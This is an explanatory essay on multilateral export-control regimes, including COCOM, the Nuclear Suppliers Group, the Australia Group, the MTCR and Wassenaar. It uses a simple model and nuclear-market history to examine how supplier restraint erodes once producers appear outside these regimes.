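# How supplier export control regimes weaken as new producers emerge: COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the MTCR and Wassenaar, and what they imply for AI chips

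## What supplier export regimes are and how they work

A supplier regime is an informal group of producing states that agree on common rules for exporting sensitive goods, such as uranium, rocket engines, ingredients for nerve agents and advanced electronics. Many of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so a complete ban would stop much ordinary trade. Members instead agree on a control list of goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and each government decides which sales to allow.

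The oldest of these groups, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes its purpose as denying military and dual-use technology to the Soviet Union and its allies. Five groups operate today. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) cover nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and general dual-use technology.

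A refusal to sell hurts a buyer only if no other producer will fill the order, so each group has had to deal with producers outside it. During the Cold War embargo and in the nuclear and missile trades, governments faced the question of what happens to members' restraint when such producers appear. They face it again over the controls that the United States and a few partners place on AI chips.

### One item, from the list to the licence

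An automated peptide synthesiser is a laboratory machine that joins amino acids into short chains called peptides. Drug researchers use it routinely, but some toxins are also peptides, so the members of the Australia Group agreed to put the machine on their control list. The group's technical experts prepare such changes, and the governments adopt them by consensus, either at a meeting or through a silence procedure, in which a provisionally approved proposal passes unless a government objects by a fixed date.

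A new entry on the group's list binds exporters only once their own government writes it into national law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's licensing office, does this. It amended its regulations to carry out the decisions of four Australia Group meetings in 2023 and 2024. The amendment took effect on 23 December 2024 and added peptide synthesisers and two chemicals, according to *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some of the decisions therefore took more than a year to become American law. A state or region may add its own items, but most entries on national lists come from multilateral lists that have existed for decades, as *Revising export control lists* (2018) points out.

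Suppose an American manufacturer now receives an order from a private laboratory abroad. The manufacturer must apply for a licence before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs*, which date from before 2013 and concern a different class of goods, indicate what goes into the application: technical specifications or brochures, evidence that the customer's activities are legitimate, and in some cases an import or end-user certificate identifying who will receive and use the item. Officials may refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to the item's place on the list. The Bureau gives the example of a machine tool with no missile-related listing, whose export it blocked because the sale would have contributed materially to the spread of missiles.

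The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set the criteria for deciding whether to export the synthesiser. Officials weigh the buyer's record, including earlier refusals and diversions, and the chemical and biological activities of the buyer's country. They also consider whether the stated use is plausible, the role of any broker, and how good the export controls are in the destination and along the route. They refuse if they judge that the buyer intends the machine for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Before approving, they should also establish that the buyer will not re-export the machine, that the buyer's government would apply the same guidelines to any re-export, or that the exporting government will have a say in any later transfer.

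The MTCR leaves less to case-by-case judgement for its most sensitive goods. These fall into Category I, which covers complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg over 300 km, along with their main subsystems. Members apply a strong presumption of denial whatever the purpose of the sale and rarely license exports. They ban the export of factories for making these goods. Category II covers less sensitive components, which officials judge case by case.

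Exporters sometimes need permission to sell unlisted items too. Catch-all controls require this when a government has warned a firm that an item may end up in a weapons programme. If the firm knows this itself, it must report the sale. MTCR members adopted such controls in 2003 and NSG members in 2004.

### What members tell each other about refusals

If the United States blocks the sale of a machine to a laboratory, the laboratory might order a comparable one from a German firm. To prevent this, members of the Australia Group, the MTCR and the NSG follow a "no undercut" policy. The United States notifies the other members of the refusal, and they have agreed to consult it before approving the same or a similar item for the same customer.

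The duty is narrow. The Australia Group applies it only to "essentially identical" exports, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and performance, and the same consignee. An order from a different laboratory in the same city falls outside the rule. The rule also doesn't cover refusals that have expired or that the United States made under its catch-all controls, though the Bureau observes that many governments take catch-all refusals into account anyway. Even when the rule applies, the German government need only consult the United States, and may still grant the licence after hearing the American reasons.

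Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) promised less in its founding document. They report refusals of ordinary dual-use items in aggregate, twice a year. For more sensitive items they report each refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. One member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If a government licenses a sale that another member denied within the previous three years, it tells the rest only after the approval, by the same deadlines. The refusing government therefore has no chance to argue its case beforehand, and the goods may already have left by the time it is told.

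These notices are confidential and circulate among members. A manufacturer in a non-member country may never learn of a refusal, and its government has no duty to consult anyone.

### Political undertakings

None of the six groups rests on a treaty of its own. Instead, each member declares its own policy in parallel with the others. The Australia Group's guidelines, for example, open with a blank for the name of the government adopting them. The Zangger Committee worked in much the same way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required international inspection, known as safeguards, of exported nuclear equipment "especially designed or prepared" for certain uses, but did not define that equipment. Fifteen states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to define it. They decided at the outset that the committee's decisions would not be legally binding.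 The members accepted the resulting list by exchanging notes among themselves, and most then sent identical letters to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections (Zangger Committee, 2026).

The MTCR calls itself "an informal political understanding" and has no provisions for verification or compliance; governments raise doubts about a member's conduct bilaterally. COCOM also remained a "gentlemen's agreement", which according to Lind and Mastanduno suited governments that wanted to play down their trade discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Of the five groups now operating, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has described its own limits most fully. Its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) states that its guidelines are not legally binding, that it has no mechanism for limiting supply, and that it takes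 no collective decisions on licence applications. The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna distributes its documents.

Binding law applies at two points. An exporter that ships a listed item without a licence breaks its own country's law. Internationally, the NPT and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons restrict what their parties may supply, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires all states to establish and enforce domestic controls against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But the particular list, the presumption of denial and the duty to consult remain promises. If a government breaks them, the other members can complain, but *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that no formal mechanism exists to enforce compliance. The arrangement also suits the members.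 After its June plenary, the Australia Group (2026) affirmed that all participants keep sovereign control over licensing and judge proliferation risks for themselves.

### The six groups compared

Unlike the other regimes, COCOM had its members rule on one another's sales. It met in secret, and Bown (2023) writes that its decisions had to be unanimous. Its members kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, explains that a member could export the most sensitive items to the communist states only with the consent of all the others. An approved sale was usually called a "general exception" to the embargo. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) proposed that, for a much shorter list of dual-use goods, members would instead normally approve a sale if the buyer accepted end-use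 conditions that they could verify.

The surviving groups never adopted this collective licensing. But the Australia Group, the MTCR, the NSG and Wassenaar all make their decisions by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no member objects, according to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Regime | Founded, and why | Goods covered | Members | Decisions | Can one member stop another's sale? | Source |
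|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | 1949, at the start of the Cold War; ended 1994 | Nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods for communist states | 17 by 1989 | Unanimity | Yes, for the most sensitive goods | Lind and Mastanduno; Ford |
| Zangger Committee | 1971, to define the equipment covered by the NPT's export rule | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | 39 | Consensus | No | Zangger Committee |
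| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test | The same, plus nuclear-related dual-use goods | 48 | Consensus | No, but members consult before undercutting a refusal of dual-use goods | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made with Western supplies | Chemicals, biological agents and related equipment | 42 states and the EU | Consensus | No, but members consult before undercutting a refusal | Australia Group; Brockmann |
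| MTCR | 1987, to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | Rockets, drones, components and production equipment | 35 | Consensus | No, but members consult before undercutting a refusal | MTCR |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, to succeed COCOM | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | Consensus | No; members report an undercut afterwards | Wassenaar Arrangement; Brockmann |

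The regimes therefore set their lists and guidelines and admit new members by consensus, so any one government can keep an item off a list. Each government still decides its own sales, and the others cannot stop it from exporting a listed item. Wassenaar's founding document requires consensus for all decisions, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto has blocked several proposed additions, so NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* is misleading when it describes the regime as having no veto over list revisions. NTI is right, however, that governments keep discretion over how they apply the agreed restrictions, so members' practices can diverge.

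### Three kinds of new supplier

A government that starts to make controlled goods meets one of the conditions for joining the regimes. The Zangger Committee admits only parties to the NPT that can supply listed items, and the NSG and Wassenaar both consider a state's capacity to supply when deciding whether to admit it. Whether a new producer wants to join, and what the members can do if it does not, depend a good deal on how it got the technology.

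When a state develops the technology itself, no member has issued a licence for it, so the members have no end-use promise to invoke and no contract to suspend. They can offer the state admission to the regime, or access to other goods it still has to import, but their export rules give them no control over what it sells.

Other producers start with equipment or knowledge from a member. India's 1974 test alarmed the nuclear suppliers because it showed that states could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. The supplier has some hold over such recipients. Under the NSG guidelines, the buyer's government gives formal assurances at the time of sale and promises not to pass on the most sensitive items, such as enrichment technology or weapons-usable material, without the exporter's prior consent. These assurances are easier to apply to a shipment than to what engineers have learned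 from it. Not every recipient becomes a producer. The Soviet Union obtained a good deal of Western technology through smuggling, espionage and third countries, and Lind and Mastanduno attribute its continuing lag mainly to an economy that could not absorb and spread what it acquired. They judge that Chinese firms are absorbing and improving on the technology they acquire. If so, the difference between a state that received a technology and one that developed it will fade.

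A private network of traders, brokers and engineers poses a different problem because it is not a government and so cannot join a regime. It may buy parts from firms in member countries and sell them, or the designs, to customers no member would license. Members can respond only through police work and licensing checks. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, officials should examine the role of intermediaries, and governments should have measures against illicit brokering. Wassenaar's members exchange information on acquisition networks, their routes and the companies involved.

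Second-tier suppliers are states and networks that supply a technology from outside the regime, whether they acquired it from others or developed it themselves. Few such governments have joined a regime in recent years. Brockmann counted no new NSG member after 2013, and the group still had 48 members in 2026. India was the last state to join the MTCR, in 2016, and Wassenaar, in 2017. It was also the last to join the Australia Group, in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025). Governments can declare that they will follow a regime's guidelines without joining it. Albania and Montenegro made such declarations to the Australia Group in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. In the NSG, such a declaration brings no rights or privileges, and members do not actively verify it.

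## Why suppliers hold back sales, and why a new producer weakens the reason

A government that refuses a sale gives up income now to avoid harm later. The members of a supplier regime cannot force one another to refuse, so each has to decide that refusing is worth the lost income. That judgment depends in part on whether the buyer can get the item elsewhere.

### A small model of refusal

Suppose a government can put a rough money value on the harm that all states together will suffer if a particular buyer gets a particular item. Call this D. The supplying state bears only a share of it, s. P is the profit it loses by refusing, and p is the chance that its refusal really leaves the buyer without the item. Refusing makes sense when

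p × s × D > P

Suppose D = 100, s = 0.4 and P = 10. If nobody else makes the item, p is 1, and refusing the sale spares the supplier an expected harm of 40 at a cost of 10. If a producer outside the regime starts to sell something comparable and p falls to 0.2, the refusal averts a harm of only 8 and still costs 10. The government then does better to approve the sale, even though the buyer is as dangerous as before and its weapons would hurt the supplier just as much. With these numbers, restraint ends once p drops below 0.25. American officials consider much the same thing when they apply the foreign-availability test, which concerns whether the buyer can get a comparable item from a producer outside the controls.

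One newcomer may not be enough to make selling the better choice. Suppose each outside producer, deciding independently, has a 40 per cent chance of turning the buyer away. With one such producer, p is 0.4 and refusing is still better (16 against 10). With two, p is 0.16 and selling is better (6.4 against 10). A newcomer may also reduce P, because a member that has to compete for the order can expect to earn less from it. If P fell to 5 in the first example, refusing would again be better (8 against 5). Members can therefore keep refusing to sell after an outsider arrives, particularly where the outsider would probably have won the order even if they had competed for it.

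Members also differ in how much of the harm falls on them. At p = 0.2, a state that bears 90 per cent of the harm still prefers to refuse, because it averts 18 and gives up 10, while a state that bears 40 per cent averts only 8 and prefers to sell. The two governments can therefore agree on every fact about the buyer and the outsider and still disagree about the licence. A state that bears 5 per cent would sell even if it were the only producer in the world, since refusing would avert a harm of 5 and give up 10. It is then as much of a problem for the other members as an outsider, unless they pay it to refuse or penalise it for selling. The "no undercut" policy deals with a milder version of this problem by giving members some assurance that others in the group will not make a sale they have refused.

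Economists have modelled the arms trade along similar lines. *The arms trade and arms control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) describes a few suppliers who care about both profits and the security consequences of a sale, and many buyers who worry about their regional rivals. It examines whether a suppliers' cartel could last if it taxed arms exports and passed the proceeds to the recipients. *The Arms Trade Game* (Levine and Smith, 2000) starts from the damage that free trade in arms can do to national security, which gives governments something to gain by coordinating their controls. *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation* (Levine and Smith, 2000) considers buyers who can learn to make the weapons themselves. Controls give those buyers a stronger incentive to do so, so refusing a sale can itself lower p.

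### The contrast with a price cartel

An ordinary price cartel holds together for a different reason than a supplier regime, though people often call supplier regimes cartels. In the textbook model, presented in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on collusion, n identical firms make the same product at the same cost, and all customers buy from the firm with the lowest price. If every firm charges the monopoly price, each earns 1/n of the monopoly profit in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit for one period, but the others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm earns a profit afterwards.

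Whether cheating pays depends on how much a firm values future income. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. For each firm in a cartel of n firms, staying in is worth (1/n) ÷ (1 − δ) times one period's monopoly profit, and cheating is worth one period's monopoly profit. The firms can therefore hold the price only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, the condition in lecture notes from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and ten firms need at least 0.9.

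Every member of a price cartel would like to cheat, and only the fear of a price war stops it. A state that refuses to sell a dangerous item may have no wish to cheat. If p is 1 and its share of the harm is large, it would refuse even if it never dealt with the other suppliers again. This makes a technology regime sturdier than a price cartel while its members control the supply, which may help to explain why regimes with no penalties have lasted for decades. Once they lose that control, the regime is more fragile than a cartel. A cartel can survive a small outside producer because its members go on selling to everyone else above cost, but a single sale by an outsider may be enough to defeat a regime meant to keep a reprocessing plant out of one country.

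### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

The nuclear trade has the longest record for checking this reasoning. The idea of managing it through a cartel goes back at least to the 1970s, when *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, an article in *Foreign Policy*, observed that competing exporters were undercutting one another's safeguards. It proposed that suppliers limit exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which produce the explosive material for bombs, and accept some risk that buyers would develop the technology themselves.

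In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe, an international relations scholar at Bilkent University, turned this into a general theory. She divides the market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Suppliers mostly want market share. A buyer with several suppliers to choose from can start a bidding war, and can bargain for laxer inspections as well as lower prices and better reactors. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose among 210 different groups of four to play against each other. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one supplier benefits, because that supplier knows the buyer could go to the others.

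In the model's terms, Gheorghe's ordinary suppliers have a low s and her great powers a high one. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had few qualms about nuclear exports in the early years, partly because they expected the superpowers to deal with the spread of weapons. The great powers must therefore organise the suppliers into a cartel that bars the most dangerous sales and requires full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material. They manage this best when there is only one great power, though two can do it if their rivalry is mild. She expects control to be weakest, and the number of nuclear states to rise sharply, when several great powers compete intensely.

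To test the theory, Gheorghe identified who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using documents from twenty archives and sources in eight languages. For the overall trends, she counted only countries that had made a sale, and only sales of whole facilities. She then compared the market with the spread of weapons in three periods.

| Period | Great powers | Expected control of the market | Change in number of nuclear-armed states |
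|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | Weak | Seven gained |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | Strong | Two gained |
| 1991–2014 | One | Very strong | One gained (North Korea), one gave them up (South Africa) |

The counts fit, though less closely than they appear to. The seven early cases include the United States and Britain, which are not among the eight states that Gheorghe lists as having used the nuclear market for their programmes. Without those two, five states armed themselves in the first thirty years, or one every six years, and the rate slowed only slightly to one every eight years between 1975 and 1990. The trade itself gives stronger support. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, and the few that went ahead carried strict safeguards. Gheorghe also finds that no state that began pursuing the bomb in the later Cold War obtained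 one. Twelve states were seeking nuclear weapons, or the ability to build them at short notice, between 1975 and 1980, but by 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still doing so.

### India, South Korea and Romania

Indian officials were skilled at letting each supplier know about the others. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then neither confirmed nor denied that they had a Soviet deal. The United States joined Canada in selling India a reactor called CIRUS, and offered ten tons of heavy water, which this type of reactor needs to run. American analysts acknowledged that India might have bought the water elsewhere if it had been able to wait. India also benefited from competition among allies. It signed an agreement with France in 1951, then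 got a better reactor design, and more control over it, from Britain.

American policymakers had concluded that they could not stop the trade and would have more influence over it as sellers. The inequality leaves this motive out. A supplier that expects the buyer to succeed anyway may sell to attach conditions that it hopes will reduce D. This failed with India, which refused international safeguards on the facilities it imported and preferred separate arrangements with each supplier. The Canadian reactor and a reprocessing plant that used American technology proved essential to making the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

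South Korea tried something similar after 1969, when President Nixon began to reduce American forces abroad. It sought heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. France promised the United States that it would withdraw if it received compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless Seoul cancelled the French deal, and Washington threatened to stop funding reactors it had already sold. Seoul began to back down in January 1976 and gave up its wider ambition by 1981.

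The NSG adopted its guidelines only in that same January, after most of the pressure had taken place. Although Gheorghe presents the case as the work of this new cartel, it is better evidence of what a superpower can do by paying one ally and threatening another than of what common rules can do. Success also depended on Washington having to persuade only a few governments.

Romania's case is harder to interpret. In the 1960s and 1970s its government played British, French, Canadian and American sellers off against each other, and it signed for five Canadian power reactors. In 1978, two years after the NSG agreed on its guidelines, a French firm sold it hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel, at a much better price and with less intrusive inspections than an American firm offered. Romanian scientists used them to extract plutonium in the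 mid-1980s. The effort ended after Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had driven it, fell from power in 1989. Gheorghe credits the stronger NSG of the 1990s, which made it almost impossible for Romania to buy the equipment it still lacked. Ceaușescu's fall would probably have ended the programme anyway, and we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

Gheorghe expects competition among suppliers to return as China and Russia challenge American dominance. Her example is Saudi Arabia, which bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and has since sought power reactors and enrichment technology from several suppliers. If the United States insists on strict conditions, the Saudis can turn to China, and she thinks Washington and Moscow would then be tempted to relax their own terms. Her recent book, *Market of Doom*, keeps the same three periods and adds four countries. China and Israel, like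 India, exploited the commercial rivalry of the early Cold War, while Brazil and Iraq came later and faced suppliers who were acting together.

### Treaties, norms and learning

The political scientist Bryan Early, reviewing the 2019 article for the online forum H-Diplo/ISSF (*Article Review 136*, 2020), accepts the trends but doubts the article's explanation for them. He argues that the growth of treaties and norms explains them more easily: the NPT, then nuclear-weapon-free zones, the 1996 test-ban treaty and the UN's Resolution 1540 on export controls. These accumulated over the same decades in which the number of states seeking the bomb declined, and none depends on how many great powers there are.

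He also suggests that suppliers learned the risk from experience. In the 1950s the United States promoted nuclear technology abroad without fully seeing the danger, and India's test came as a shock. If so, suppliers will never again share enrichment and reprocessing technology as freely as they did at the start, however many suppliers there are.

Gheorghe anticipated part of this objection. She grants that the NPT and international inspectors added to the pressure on suppliers, but calls the NSG the key instrument. The timing supports her on the treaty. The NPT came into force in 1970, yet in the middle of that decade France still hoped to sell sensitive plants to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. India had stayed outside the treaty. However, the timing does not favor her account over the learning explanation, because India's test prompted both the suppliers' new caution and the creation of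 the NSG.

In the model, learning raises the supplier's estimate of the harm, D, while a cartel raises p. The two explanations predict different behavior only when many suppliers compete again. Suppliers that have learned would still refuse to sell, as long as their estimate of the harm had grown enough to offset the fall in p. Early points out that Gheorghe had no period with several great powers to study. He would take a sharp increase in sensitive transfers and new nuclear states over the following 10 to 20 years as vindicating her theory, so the test can't be complete before 2030.

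### Which states give sensitive help

Both sides of that debate assume that suppliers either don't want the buyer to get the bomb or don't much care. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that some suppliers want the buyer to succeed. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, assembled data on transfers of sensitive nuclear materials and technology, covering 1951 to 2000 according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008). The supplier's strategic position was the most important factor in these transfers, and the data did not support economic explanations.

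In *Exporting the Bomb*, a talk about his book of that title, Kroenig (2010) argues that nuclear weapons in new hands constrain strong states more than weak ones. He calls a state strong in relation to a buyer if it could invade that buyer. Once the buyer has nuclear weapons, the strong state can no longer intervene safely or make credible threats, and regional crises may drag it in. It also has to spend diplomatic and intelligence effort on the new nuclear state, and its promises of protection are worth less to allies who can defend themselves. A state that could never have invaded the buyer loses none of this, and may even gain if the new weapons tie down a rival.

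Kroenig concludes from this that states are more likely to give sensitive help when they are weak relative to the recipient, when they share an enemy with it, and when they do not depend on a superpower that could punish them. The shared enemy matters most for the model because it can make s negative. With s = −0.1 and D = 100, the supplier gains 10 from the buyer's success and would give the item away.

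Some governments did roughly that. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, writes that the Soviet Union "loaned" China key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. France built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967. Gheorghe's book lists both countries among those that benefited from commercial rivalry, but Kroenig's explanation fits them better for the most sensitive equipment. He also reports that Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, found strategic rather than economic motives behind civilian nuclear exports, which are closer to Gheorghe's subject. Her detailed evidence of bidding in India and Romania still stands, but it mostly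 concerns reactors, which involved large contracts and a less direct danger.

Such help is rare. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, Kroenig counts three that received sensitive assistance: China, Israel and Pakistan. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), reviewing the book, thinks the theory works exceptionally well for France, whose archives are open and whose government saw Israel's enemy Egypt as a threat because of Egypt's actions in Algeria. He is much less convinced by Pakistan, where the network of the engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology and the state's part in the trade is unclear. A sum that is trivial for a government may be very tempting to an individual, and a model that treats each state as a single actor cannot account for that. The same objection applies to Gheorghe, who counts governments as suppliers but not firms or private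 traders.

Kroenig and Gheorghe disagree most sharply about China. Kroenig expected that as China's forces became able to operate further from home, its government would worry more about nuclear weapons in distant regions and reduce its exports of sensitive technology. In 2008 he thought this change might already be under way. Gheorghe, writing a decade later, expected China's rise to weaken the suppliers' common front, and pointed to its continuing nuclear sales to Pakistan.

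## COCOM: allied vetoes, exceptions and outside producers, 1949–1994

COCOM's members had a common enemy, together made most of the advanced equipment it wanted to buy, and could each veto the others' most sensitive sales. The embargo still leaked, and most of the well-documented leaks began inside the group.

### Lists, exceptions and vetoes

American, British and French officials negotiated COCOM in secret and completed the agreement in November 1949. The committee began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted that anyone had ever put the agreement in writing.

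At first, American aid helped hold COCOM's members to its controls. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in economic and military aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for ending aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist states. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and no president ever ended a country's aid under the act.

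Members rarely argued about the munitions and atomic energy lists. The industrial list was harder to agree on because it covered dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers. Members could not sell embargoed items on this list without the committee's permission. They could sell some other items up to a fixed quantity, and for the rest they only had to monitor how the buyer used the goods and report the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it to 118 by July 1958, and it had 149 items in 1976.

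A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which sought the other members' unanimous consent at a weekly meeting in Paris. OTA's chapter gives the results for four years:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 137 |
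| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 220 |

Members rejected about 2% of requests. The United States made about 40% of all requests, and none of its requests was rejected. Every member held a veto, but in practice it was mostly the United States that used it. In 1977 the American delegation objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed.

Other governments complained more about waiting than about refusals. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, but American agencies often took longer. Congress's auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that some American officials did not know the deadline existed. European firms that were delayed suspected Washington of deliberately holding up American firms' competitors.

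Lind and Mastanduno write that exceptions ran into the thousands each year during détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s. The counts in the table are lower, but exceptions did increase. Members approved about 500 requests a year from 1971 to 1973 and more than three times as many in 1975. The value of approved sales rose from $8 million in 1968 to $214 million in 1977.

Computers made up 63 per cent of the 1977 total, so it is hard to read the growth simply as a loss of discipline. Computers improved so fast that a list revised every few years was bound to include machines that had lost their military importance, and exceptions were one way to correct for that. Some exceptions probably did harm. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell precision machines for making ball bearings, which likely helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their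 missiles. Lind and Mastanduno add that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too.

A government could also go ahead after a refusal by declaring a "national interest" exception, but members did this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government settled an awkward case with its main allies instead of taking it to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

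### Britain's break with the China list

During the Korean War the members set up a separate China Committee and agreed to deny China many goods that the Soviet Union could buy. The gap between the Soviet and Chinese embargo lists, called the "China differential", widened in 1954, when members shortened the Soviet list and left most of the Chinese list in place.

For some items on the China list, a member only had to tell the committee after making a sale, and governments began to use this procedure much more freely in the second half of 1956. Exceptions for that year came to $79 million, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957).

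In May 1957 France proposed ending within a year the differential, under which members controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to Russia. The United States offered to free many items if members would tighten control of the others. After two weeks of bargaining, a majority that included the United States accepted a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. *Trade with China* (The Press, 1957) reported that the British government thought it "farcical" to keep from China what Russia could buy. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would in future use the same lists for both countries (Hansard, 1957). He expected most of the other members to follow, and the differential ended that year.

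COCOM's unanimity rule let the United States veto a shorter control list, but the rule could not preserve the longer list because the committee had no means of making Britain apply it.

The CIA's figures help to explain why Britain saw little point in keeping the differential. China could already get most of the restricted goods by transshipment through other countries, so the differential mainly raised the price it paid. The CIA estimated that lowering controls to the Soviet level would save China up to $35 million a year in transport costs and premiums, compared with recorded imports from the non-communist world of $408 million in 1956. In the model's terms, p was low for these goods, and Britain gave up trade by refusing to sell them.

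Members brought back a narrower differential in the late 1960s to hinder China's nuclear tests, simplifying licensing for 42 items bound for the Soviet Union but keeping the stricter procedure for China. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) traces how this differential eroded, using Japanese, American, Chinese and British archives. Members competed hard for Chinese orders while they negotiated the rules down together, and by March 1975 they had freed every item except computers. The computer restriction had some effect. In 1972 the Japanese government wanted Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei to take computers to Beijing as gifts, but it could not get COCOM's approval. Gong argues that this mixture of rivalry and cooperation wore down the embargo, since governments that disagreed about security could still agree to sell.

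### The pipeline dispute

The United States bore more of the cost of competing with the Soviet Union than its allies did, and it wanted a wider embargo. In November 1962 it tried to cut off supplies of large steel pipe to stop the Soviet Union from finishing an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in COCOM. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts. Britain, Italy and Japan sold pipe anyway, the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe-making, and the pipeline was finished about a year late.

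Twenty years later the dispute was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. West Germany, France and Italy wanted the gas to diversify their energy supplies, and their firms wanted the equipment orders. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms working under American licences, and applied them to deals already under way.

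The governments of France, Britain, West Germany and Italy defied the order, as did their firms, and the United States penalised several of the firms. It lifted the controls in November 1982, after the allies agreed to joint studies of East–West trade, according to OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983). European officials found the American position hypocritical, because Reagan had ended an embargo on grain, the one export in which the United States dominated the Soviet market. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher complained that the pipeline ban had cost jobs in Britain.

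Observers disagreed at the time about whether the ban had delayed the pipeline. Lind and Mastanduno judge that it left the Soviet Union almost untouched. They treat the episode as a warning about using American law against allied firms. American officials have more recently threatened to do this to Dutch and Japanese makers of chip equipment. The threat has some force when a firm cannot do without American technology. In 1982 it failed because four governments were willing to back their firms and thought the sale was in their own interest.

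### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the 1970s, French firms sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that exceeded COCOM's limits. French officials later said that the machines were only slightly over the limit, that détente had been in fashion and that COCOM had not worked very well. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, had turned down Soviet requests for similar equipment but changed its mind after learning of the French sales.

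Toshiba Machine supplied the milling machines, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. A shipyard in Leningrad used the equipment to make quieter submarine propellers. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the suppliers also updated the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984, and they did not bother to route the goods through a third country. Norway's trade ministry listed its part of the shipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as older models that COCOM did not control.

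The United States punished both suppliers after the sales came to light in 1987. Galeev and Sastry call this the only evasion of COCOM's rules that drew a strong American response, and they attribute some of the anger to American worries about Japanese industrial competition.

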